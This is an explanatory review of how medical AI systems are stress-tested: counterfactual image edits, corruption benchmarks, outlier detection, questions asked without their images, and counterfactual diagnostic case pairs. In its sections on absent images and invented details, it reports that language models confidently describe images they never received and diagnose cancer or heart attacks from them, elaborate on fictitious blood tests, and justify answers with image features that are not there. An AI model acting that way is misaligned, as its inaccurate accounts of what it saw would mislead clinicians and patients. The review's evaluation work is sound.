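*RadEdit* measured how editing a chosen feature changed a model's answer. Researchers can also choose the answer first and use a generator to find what has to change in the image to produce it. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) did this for five classifiers of skin lesions, including two from smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generator produced one version that the classifier scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant, with both as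 close to the original as possible.

Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images in random order, without knowing which version was which, and recorded how the two versions differed. For every classifier, they noted a difference in how dark the lesion was in most pairs. The malignant version was usually darker, which matches how dermatologists judge melanoma, except with one classifier tested on a type of close-up image that was not in its training data. But the versions also differed in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which are poor reasons to suspect cancer.

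Because one pair can differ in several ways, these observations don't show how much each feature matters. How strongly a change affects the classifier may not match how noticeable it is to dermatologists. The colour balance is easy to test separately by changing only that feature in real photographs.

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) tested how much tissue structure and stain colour each contributed when edited images of colorectal cancer changed a classifier's prediction of whether the tumour had a particular genetic instability. For each edited image, they made one hybrid with the original structure and the edited colours, and another with the edited structure and the original colours. Most of the change in the prediction came from the structure, though the researchers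 call the split approximate because no program separates stain from structure perfectly.

### Three tests of an edit

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three tests from Pearl's theory of counterfactuals. Let x be an image with attributes a, such as the patient's age and sex, and let f(x, a, a*) be the image the editor returns for requested attributes a*.

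| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Composition: an edit that changes nothing returns the original | f(x, a, a) = x |
| Reversibility: undoing the edit restores the original | f(f(x, a, a*), a*, a) = x |
| Effectiveness: the result has the requested attributes | attributes of f(x, a, a*) = a* |

For the first two, a tester measures the average pixel difference between the two images. Repeating the empty edit several times makes small errors easier to see. For the third, the tester runs a separate classifier for each attribute. If the edit should change only the patient's sex, the requested attributes a* include the patient's original age, so the age classifier should give the same result as before.

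*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests stricter checks, such as whether changing two attributes one after the other gives the same image as changing both at once.

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless editor, one that always returns the original image, gets a perfect score on the first two tests. Only the third test reveals the problem, and its result depends on the classifiers. If the pneumothorax classifier actually detects drains, an editor that removes the drain and leaves the pneumothorax will pass. Monteiro and colleagues warn testers to check that these classifiers don't use shortcuts.

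Not all three tests apply to every editor. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the first because it is not well defined for diffusion models that exaggerate the effect of a prompt, as RadEdit does. With a large w, the model pushes the image further towards the prompt even if the image already matches it.

Passing all three would still not prove that an edit is causally right. Suppose women's hearts are 12 cm wide on average and men's 13 cm, with the same symmetrical spread around each average. To turn a woman's X-ray into a man's, one editor adds 1 cm to the heart's width and another subtracts the width from 25 cm. Both produce the right average and spread for men, but a woman with a 14 cm heart becomes a man with a 15 cm heart under the first editor and an 11 cm heart under the second.

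If both editors leave the image alone when asked for no change, both pass every test. Undoing either edit gives 14 cm again, and both produce male hearts with the right average and spread. Yet a system that looks for enlarged hearts would probably react very differently to the two images. Monteiro and colleagues explain that several causal models can generate the same data, so the data alone cannot identify the true one. Only our knowledge of anatomy makes the first editor more plausible, since a woman with a large heart for her sex would presumably also have had a large heart for a man if she had been male.

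### Does the system react to the editor?

A system might change its answer because it detects traces left by the editing program, such as unnaturally smooth texture, rather than because a feature is missing. Doctors can't rule this out by looking at the images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell edited images from real ones, but a network may pick up patterns that people miss.

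Traces of editing are especially troublesome when researchers edit only one class of images. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), researchers used the image editor Nano Banana to add a small calcified spot to normal chest X-rays and left the pneumonia X-rays unedited. Any trace of the editor would appear only in the normal X-rays.

The studies above partly answer this objection. In RadEdit's COVID-19 and pneumothorax experiments, the comparison networks did much better on the same edited images, which suggests that the edits were good, though another network could still be more sensitive to traces of editing. The first network failed in those two experiments by keeping its old answer, which traces explain less naturally than they would a changed answer. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues compared two generated versions, so any trace that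 the generator leaves in both can't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues also compared generated images, and they trained a network to tell these from real ones. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance, but they tested this only on X-rays of healthy people.

A more direct reply is a control edit, which uses the same program but changes nothing relevant to the diagnosis. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, erased lesions from 219 images, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and pictures from colonoscopies. For each image they made a control in which the same program filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. They asked models whether the finding was present, and counted it as denied if the model said no or referred the case to a doctor. Their score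 is

share denied after erasing − share denied after the control edit

A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it denies the finding whenever it detects editing. Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They answered correctly for 83% to 89% of the images with lesions, but reported the finding in 41% to 62% of the images from which the researchers had erased it.

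The team also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images. It denied the finding in 90.4% of erased images and 14.6% of controls, for a score of 0.76. Since it had learned from the same kinds of edit, it had every opportunity to learn their traces, and a network trained to spot control edits could do so with an AUC of 0.83. The researchers therefore tried other edits on an early version of the model, using 143 lesions that it had found in the original images:

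| Area the program filled in | Finding denied |
|---|---|
| An area away from the lesion | 4.2% |
| A ring around the lesion | 7.7% |
| The whole lesion, with its original pixels then pasted back | 7.0% |
| Half of the lesion | 19.6% |
| The whole lesion | 86.7% |

The model's answers depended mostly, but not entirely, on how much of the lesion was gone. When the edits were made with a program not used in training, the model wrongly reported 20.3% of intact lesions as absent after a ring edit and 12.6% after an edit further away, so an edit close to the lesion may have some effect of its own. Including control edits in training reduced these errors. After control edits with the same unfamiliar program, a version trained only on erased lesions reported 43.2% of intact lesions as absent, compared with 16.0% for a version also trained on control edits.

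A control edit can't show that the erased lesion is gone. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images were edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. For instance, a tumour may have pushed the surrounding tissue aside, and that displacement remains visible after the tumour is erased. Some of the commercial models' apparent errors may therefore have been correct readings. On the 20 images where the specialists didn't see the finding, those models still reported it 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

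A control edit also does not show that a result carries over to unedited images. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos. Each pair came from one patient and had one frame with a polyp and one without. They scored the models the same way as on the edited images, with the polyp-free frame replacing the erased image and the polyp frame replacing the control. MedScope-4B had been far ahead on the edited images, but on the unedited frames it scored 0.24, no better than the model it was built from, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.47.

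## Noise, outliers and missing inputs

RadEdit and MedScope-4B changed one feature of an image and left the rest readable. Other tests damage the whole image, present a case unlike anything in the training data, or leave out part of the input. A diagnosis is not always the right response to these tests. For example, a system that never received the patient's X-ray should ask for it.

### Damaging an image in steps

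To test the effect of noise, a program damages ordinary test images by a known amount. For grain, it changes every pixel separately:

new value = old value + σ × random number

The random numbers have mean zero and standard deviation one, so σ sets the strength of the noise. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, motion blur only with those along one line, and a loss of contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness.

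The usual design comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which applied 15 kinds of damage to everyday photographs at five levels of severity. Some kinds, such as fog, don't occur in a scanner. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) matches the damage to the type of medical image, such as air bubbles and stain deposits for tissue slides, and speckle for retinal scans. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses motion blur to imitate the effect of patient movement, and changes in brightness to imitate inconsistent exposure.

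Testers then plot accuracy against severity. Suppose system A is right on 90% of clean images and 60% of badly damaged ones, while system B is right on 80% and 75%. If a hospital has only these two kinds of image, A makes fewer mistakes when less than 40% of them are badly damaged, and B makes fewer above that. The better choice therefore also depends on how often the hospital's scanners produce badly damaged images.

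Two kinds of damage at the same severity level may not be equally harsh. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), which tested image classifiers on photographs, set the levels for six new kinds of damage by measuring how much they changed the images. At the highest level, the new kinds were still often harsher than the standard ones. If a system loses more accuracy from lost scan lines than from blur, the tester may have damaged the images with lost scan lines more.

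### Forty models on damaged scans

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) based its levels of image damage on what doctors can still see. Three radiologists viewed each kind of damage on a continuous scale and marked a mild level, at which the diagnostic features remain intact, and a severe level, at which diagnosis is difficult but still possible. The study applied 18 kinds of damage to seven types of medical image and tested 40 language models with multiple-choice questions about them. Before the test, the radiologists removed about 8.3% of the questions because the damage had destroyed the evidence or the text gave away the answer. Keeping the questions with destroyed evidence would have penalised models for failing on images that no doctor could read.

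The table gives the average accuracy of the 40 models over both levels of damage, and the loss compared with clean images.

| Kind of damage | Accuracy on damaged images | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in intensity | 63.5% | 2.0 |
| Low resolution and blur | 59.2% | 3.0 |
| Noise | 57.1% | 3.2 |
| Motion | 59.8% | 4.6 |
| Scanner artifacts | 54.2% | 5.4 |
| All kinds | 58.8% | 3.6 |

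Scanner artifacts include streaks in a CT image computed from too few X-ray views. Liu and colleagues suggest that these artifacts do the most harm because the everyday pictures models train on contain nothing like them. But some kinds of damage apply only to certain scans, so the rows also differ in their images and questions.

The paper describes the drop in accuracy as a collapse, which is too strong a word for these averages. Most of the loss came at the severe level, but even if all of it had, accuracy at that level would have fallen by only about seven points on average. The better models were not much more resistant; GPT-5 lost 4.2 points. The models ranked in much the same order on 2,000 questions about images with real damage.

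A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. The models' accuracy fell by 4.5 points on questions about recognising anatomy and by only 2.2 points on diagnostic questions. But they answered just 28.8% of the diagnostic questions on damaged images correctly, so many of those answers may have been guesses, and grain in an image does not make guesses less accurate.

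Liu's team also asked whether the models became less certain as the images got worse. They ran each question ten times and measured how far the answers agreed:

confidence = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree, and K is the number of options. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, and the gap widened as image damage increased. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two quantities are on different scales. For example, a model that chooses one of four options nine times and another once has a confidence of 0.77, not 0.90. The widening is more informative because it means agreement between runs fell less than accuracy did. A hospital therefore could not rely on disagreement between runs to warn it of a bad image.

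### Random noise and the smallest harmful change

A tester can also search for the smallest change to an input that alters the system's answer. This change may be far too faint for a person to notice, even when the system tolerates very grainy images.

To see why, suppose a system adds up contributions from 10,000 pixels, and a faint change can move each contribution up or down by one unit. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the total typically moves by about √10,000 = 100 units. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 10,000 units. If the alarm threshold is 1,000 units away, random changes would practically never reach it, while coordinated changes could do so at a tenth of the permitted strength. Real networks are more complicated, but a coordinated change can still have far more effect than a random one of the same size.

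Testing with random noise estimates how often a system fails at a given noise level, while an adversarial search shows how small a change can make it fail. As with other adversarial cases, the search result is weak evidence of how often patients would be affected, because scanner noise is not tailored to push a particular network over its threshold. The result matters more if someone has a reason to tamper with images, for instance to support a false insurance claim.

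### Three kinds of outlier

Noise leaves a case recognisable. An outlier is far from the training data, and the right response depends on why.

| Outlier | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme but real value | Blood glucose of 40 mmol/L in a diabetic emergency | Use it |
| Impossible value | Body temperature of 98.6°C, a Fahrenheit reading with the wrong unit | Query it |
| Disease absent from the training data | A chest X-ray showing a condition the system never learned | Abstain and refer the case to a doctor |

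A test set needs both genuine extreme values and erroneous ones. A system that discards every unusual number would fail on a patient whose extreme values are real, who may be the sickest in the hospital, while one that accepts every number might diagnose an extraordinary fever from a faulty temperature reading.

Checking whether a value is possible catches only some unit errors. American laboratories usually report glucose in milligrams per decilitre, and British ones in millimoles per litre, a unit 18 times as large. A result of 30 mmol/L is dangerously high, but 30 mg/dL is dangerously low, and both occur in real patients. If somebody records such a result with the wrong unit, only other information in the record, such as the patient's symptoms or an earlier result, can reveal the mistake. A tester can build a counterfactual pair by giving the same low reading to a patient who is sweating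 and confused after too much insulin and to one who has been thirsty and urinating heavily for days. The system should use the reading in the first case and query it in the second.

A system can't correctly identify a disease it never learned. The networks in *CheXseen* tended to report "no disease" in this situation, which is worse than abstaining and referring the case to a doctor. But a system that referred every case would be useless, so a tester has to report both the share of unfamiliar cases the system refers and the share of familiar cases it refers unnecessarily.

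The false-positive rate matters a great deal when unfamiliar diseases are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have one, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 10% of everybody else. It sends 9 + 99 = 108 patients to a doctor, and only one in twelve of those has an unfamiliar disease.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Researchers can create unfamiliar images without inventing a disease by leaving a real one out of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does this with five collections of small medical images and a COVID-19 collection. In what it calls "near" cases, it trains on some of the classes in a collection and treats the others as unfamiliar. If a collection has only two classes, they are healthy and diseased. In "far" cases, the unfamiliar images come from a different collection.

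Near cases are the better test of whether a system would flag a disease it wasn't trained on. A detector can pass many far cases by distinguishing skin photographs from X-rays, which is useful if somebody uploads the wrong file but doesn't show whether it would flag an unknown lung disease. Averaging near and far cases into one score could make a detector look much safer than it is.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 methods for adding an outlier detector to a trained network, using 14 datasets of microscope slides, endoscopy images and brain scans. The methods that do best on everyday photographs were likely to be a poor choice for medical images. A hospital therefore needs results for its own type of image, and preferably for diseases left out of training.

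### Invented signs and tests

In text, a tester can invent a detail that no system has encountered. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Klang and colleagues (2025) created 300 doctor-checked vignettes, each containing one invented detail. Examples in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". A system should query the detail, as it should an impossible temperature. Six language models instead treated it as real and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases.

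Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, an account from the researchers' institution, reports that the errors fell sharply when the prompt included one line warning that the information might be inaccurate. But such a warning might also make a model doubt real findings. A tester could check for this by adding vignettes in which the unfamiliar name belongs to a rare but genuine test, and counting how often the model wrongly questions it.

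These tests are easy to score because any substantive explanation of something that doesn't exist must be wrong. In Allaf and Ozcan (2026), *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, 45 of 100 questions about orthodontics name something that doesn't exist. But the resulting error rates don't measure how often a model errs in everyday use, because doctors seldom ask about tests that don't exist. Nonexistent terms might more often come from misspellings or mistakes by dictation software. Every fabrication also counts equally in these rates, although Allaf and Ozcan point out that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things. A model can also explain a fictitious blood test at length and still get the diagnosis right.

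### Microsoft's tests without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft gave language models multiple-choice questions from the image quizzes of two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, with and without the images. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The text often asked only for the diagnosis and listed five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

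The table shows accuracy with the image, then without it. A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly in both conditions.

| Model | JAMA, 1,141 questions | NEJM, 743 questions | NEJM, 175 that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
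| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The small losses on the JAMA questions are not a fault, because clinicians judged that the text was enough to answer most of them, and a good doctor would also answer from the text. The 175 questions are more revealing because GPT-5 got 66 of them right without the image, far too many to be luck when guessing would give about 35. Four of the five models in the table scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

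When Gu and colleagues then changed the order of the answer options, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, or by 10 questions. They take this as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer. But with the image, GPT-5 answered 8 more questions correctly after the same change. They suggest that the rise may be due to chance, or that the wrong options interfere less when a model has the image. The fall of 10 questions could also be mostly chance, and o4-mini's score without the image did not change.

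Replacing the wrong options had a clearer effect. The researchers swapped them, one by one, for options from unrelated questions.

| Wrong options replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without the image | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5 with the image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

With the image, the new options make the question easier because they are obviously wrong. Without the image, GPT-5 no longer did better than guessing. It would probably have kept some of its advantage if it had been favouring diagnoses that tend to be correct in this quiz, so that advantage must have come largely from the combination of options.

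### Memorised questions and refusals

A model could use that clue if it has memorised the question. The NEJM quiz is public, so the model may have seen the same five options with their answer during training. It could also infer the answer from the way people write quizzes. Wrong options usually resemble the right one, so the diagnosis that has most in common with the others is a good guess. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have memorised some questions.

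Memorisation would also inflate the score with the image. Suppose GPT-5 knew the answer to a share k of the questions without the image and guessed the rest. Then k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.377, so k is about 22%. If it also got those questions right with the image, its accuracy on the others was about 57%, compared with 66% overall. That is still much better than the 20% expected from guessing, so the model did use the images.

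GPT-4o's 3.4% has a different cause. It often refused to answer when the image was missing, which is the right response, but the score counts a refusal as an error. Refusals may also explain part of its large drop on the full set of NEJM questions. A fairer scoring method would count right answers, wrong answers and requests for the image separately.

The prompt may partly explain why the other models answered. It said that there was an image and told them to answer only with one of the options, so a refusal would have broken an instruction. Gu's team then replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" so that the models could decline to give a diagnosis while following the instruction. In the published examples, most models still named a disease. Accuracy without the image rose by 5.2 points for GPT-5 and by 8.6 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, so these models seem to have ruled out "Unknown"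 and chosen from the remaining options. Gu's team reports that accuracy improved for every model, but in their results o3's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

Gu and colleagues also averaged five of their tests into one robustness score. The separate results are more useful than the average, which is hard to use because two of its parts conflict. One lowers a model's score for losing accuracy when the images are removed, and another lowers it for staying above 20% accuracy without them on the 175 questions. The score also penalises a model for improving when irrelevant options make a question easier, even though any competent system would do the same.

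### When the image supports another answer

For 40 questions, the Microsoft team replaced the image with one that made a different option correct, but left the question text and options unchanged. A model that ignored the image would keep its old answer and be wrong.

| Model | Original image | Replacement image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
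| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting what an image shows. The results support a weaker claim, because GPT-5 gave the new answer about half the time, which it could not have done by repeating the old one.

The new questions may also have been harder. The originals came from a quiz whose editors chose striking pictures, while the researchers found the replacements with Google's image search and checked them by hand. They acknowledge that a replacement may be less clear or fit several diagnoses. Memorisation could also widen the gap by raising scores on the original images.

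The kind of mistake helps separate these explanations. A model that relies on a remembered answer will repeat the diagnosis for the original image, while a model that has trouble interpreting the new image may choose any wrong option. The paper shows the five models' answers to nine replacement images, three for each of three questions. Of these 45 answers, 18 were right, 12 gave the diagnosis for the original image, and 15 gave another wrong diagnosis. All five models mistook one image of a cerebral aneurysm for Paget disease, a bone disorder. Three questions chosen as illustrations can't settle the matter, but in these examples difficulty explains at least as many errors as reliance on the remembered answer.

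Asking the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from two collections lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. The researchers also read the explanations and found that models had justified some correct answers with features absent from the image. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

### Later models and absent images

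Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, repeated the experiment with later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about images, many of them medical, and asked them without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions that testers commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

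The invented findings were often serious. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or a missing image, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a system could return a cancer diagnosis without any sign that the photograph was missing.

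Asadi's team also tested four models with and without images on six public benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. A newer model could keep less than an older one. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9% with images and 49.2% without. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% with images and 37.9% without, keeping only about half of its accuracy.

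Models can do well without images even on questions they have not memorised. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the practice questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the large commercial models and also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how people or software wrote the questions. Memorisation may therefore not be needed to explain the Microsoft results, though this does not rule it out.

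A tester who looked for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess would miss some of them. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently in the two situations, but they did not examine its internal workings, and the instruction may simply have made it more cautious.

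Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

Some of that fall comes from the method itself. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the procedure would delete about half of a flawless benchmark. It also keeps the questions whose text led all the models to wrong answers, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part. A tester could reduce the number of questions deleted because of lucky guesses by running each question several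 times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and deleting only those that a model consistently gets right.

Reliance on text can also make a model look resistant to noise, since grain in an image can't affect an answer that doesn't depend on the image. Liu's team took some of their questions from MedXpertQA. The team's radiologists removed questions that seemed answerable from the text alone, but people would probably not notice the patterns that Asadi's small model learned. Running the same questions without images would show how much of the models' accuracy on damaged scans came from the scans.

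## Changing the finding that decides the diagnosis

The Microsoft team replaced an image so that a different answer became correct. Researchers can do the same in text by rewriting a single finding. Medical teachers use a similar exercise, described by You et al., in which they ask trainees how the diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent or different. The exercise is meant to stop trainees from clinging to a first impression.

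### From a collapsed lung to a blood clot

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 counterfactual pairs covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in, along with shortness of breath, a racing heart and low oxygen. In the original version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the reference diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The altered version replaces that history with a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs. The reference diagnosis therefore becomes pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Every other line is the same, including one about a relative's collapsed lung. The model in the published example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

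The researchers made the pairs in four steps:

1. They started with simulated patients from DDXPlus, which gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. They kept only records in which the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed by less than 0.5%.
2. A language model turned each record into a first-person account.
3. Using DDXPlus's lists of typical findings, a language model picked the phrase that best separated the original diagnosis from its competitor. It then chose a finding of similar weight that is typical of the competitor, and rewrote the one sentence.
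4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the altered case. The pair stayed in the set if at least two of them agreed that the case supported the new diagnosis.

Replacing a finding is a stronger edit than deleting one, because it removes support for the old diagnosis and adds support for the new one. When a supporting finding is only deleted, the old diagnosis may still hold, as in the Bayes example. Deleting a finding also doesn't assert its opposite. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* points out that removing "no chest pain" from a record leaves the reader not knowing whether the patient has chest pain.

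### How often models kept the old diagnosis

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, which Chen and colleagues call its base accuracy. It diagnosed both the original and the altered case correctly in 15.8% of pairs. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs with a correct original diagnosis in which the model repeated that diagnosis for the altered case. GPT-5's rate was 51.9%.

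Out of 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 originals right. For the altered versions of those 54, it gave the new diagnosis in 16, the old one in 28 and some other disease in 10. The bias trap rate leaves out those 10. The final column below, calculated from the two accuracy figures, includes them.

| Model | Original right | Both right | Old diagnosis kept, if original right | Any wrong answer, if original right |
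|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 70.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns of disease so well that they overlook contrary evidence. The last column gives this theory little support, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro fits it well. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B misdiagnosed the altered case equally often when they had diagnosed the original correctly. GPT-5 more often kept the original diagnosis, while the other two more often named a third disease.

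The researchers also looked for the reasons behind the errors. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the deciding finding. In most of the rest, it mentioned the finding but didn't work through what it implied, and in some it invented a reason to dismiss the finding. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these groups, and people checked a sample. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these shares are at best a rough guide to why the errors happened.

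One possible cause is that the altered case still names the old diagnosis, since it mentions a relative's collapsed lung. In *Auditing Evidence Use*, some DDXPlus records included a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. When the researchers removed that line from one such record, BioMistral-7B no longer ranked the disease first. Qwen2.5-7B still did in its example, but by a much smaller margin. Family history is real evidence for some diseases, so models are right to use it, but they can easily give it too much weight.

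Chen's team also built a diagnostic system, ECR-Agent, that must look for evidence distinguishing the candidate diseases before it answers. Running on Qwen3-32B, it got 69.5% of originals and 24.2% of pairs right, and its bias trap rate was 33.8%. Unlike the other models, it had learned from 853 training cases drawn from the same source. When it diagnosed the original correctly, it still got the altered case wrong 65.2% of the time. MDAgent, an older system that Chen's team criticises for amplifying bias, had the same error rate. ECR-Agent therefore had higher robust accuracy than MDAgent because it diagnosed more of the original cases correctly.

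### Whether the new diagnosis is correct

The researchers deliberately picked patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable, so the edits may not have changed the correct answer.

This choice helps with the altered cases. Suppose the two diagnoses start out equally likely, and the original finding is three times as common in the old disease as in the new one. Removing it makes the new disease three times as likely as the old. Adding a finding that favours the new disease by the same factor raises the odds to 9:1, a probability of 90%, provided the two findings are independent of the rest of the record. If the old diagnosis had started out much more likely, the same edit might not have been enough to change the diagnosis.

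The original cases are more doubtful. If two diagnoses are equally probable, nobody can be right much more than half the time, so a base accuracy of 54.3% would be about as good as possible. ECR-Agent reached 69.5%, which shows that the records separate the diseases better than DDXPlus's probabilities suggest. Even so, some of the errors on the original cases were probably reasonable answers.

A near tie also affects how to read the bias trap rate, because choosing at random between the two diseases would give a rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's. But when GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly and then named one of the two diseases for the altered case, it chose the old one 64% of the time, so it was not choosing at random.

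The three models that judged the pairs were also among the models tested. This probably didn't inflate the failure rates. If anything, it should have favoured the judges, because a pair was more likely to stay in the set if they could see how it supported the new diagnosis. The wording of the judges' question is a bigger problem. They were given the intended diagnosis and asked whether the text made it "a plausible and likely diagnosis", but not whether the old diagnosis had become less likely. For the young man with chest pain, a judge could say yes and still think a collapsed lung more probable. A doctor would consider both and order a scan, but the test accepts only one answer.

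Chen and colleagues' best reply to these doubts is a review by four physicians, who checked 1,500 of the pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the diagnoses were appropriate and the edit minimal. The paper reports that 96.1% passed and says a pair had to meet all seven criteria, but the share that did can't be higher than 94.3%, the pass rate on one of them. This discrepancy is too small to matter much. A more important limitation is that the physicians were reviewing finished pairs. Chen and colleagues report no accuracy for doctors who diagnosed the altered cases without knowing the intended answer, so it is unclear how many would have chosen the old diagnosis too.

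GPT-5's decisions to keep the old diagnosis could all be reasonable only if about half of the altered cases in question supported that diagnosis at least as well as the new one. This seems unlikely given the physicians' review. The evidence that models often miss a deciding finding is therefore fairly good, but the exact rate is uncertain.

The rates also depend heavily on the cases and the form of the question. Llama3-Med42-8B, a small medical model, correctly diagnosed only 6.5% of the original MedEinst cases. It correctly diagnosed 73.4% of 500 DDXPlus records in *Auditing Evidence Use*, where it could choose from a list of 2 to 20 diagnoses and the records were not selected to be near ties between diagnoses.

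### Pairs written by clinicians

For *MamaBench*, a team of three clinicians covering obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics wrote both versions of 217 cases in the words of a patient or parent. In one, a parent describes a ten-day-old baby, delivered by a traditional birth attendant, who refuses to eat. To make the second version, the team changed as few details as they could. They replaced a symptom, made the illness more severe, changed a risk factor or the timing, or added another illness.

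*MamaBench* also reports a bias trap rate, but calculates it differently. It defines diagnostic fixation as repeating the old diagnosis, but its formula counts any wrong answer to the altered case after a correct answer to the original. By that rule, GPT-5's bias trap rate on MedEinst would be 71% instead of 51.9%. Comparing the two papers' published rates directly therefore makes the models in *MamaBench* look worse by comparison than they should.

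A model can also fail the altered case through ordinary error unrelated to the edit. If a model diagnoses 82% of cases correctly and its errors on the two versions are independent, it will get both versions right in 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of pairs. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each model.

| Model | Original right | Altered wrong, if original right | Both right | Both right, expected from ordinary errors |
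|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 52.4% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% | 30.0% |

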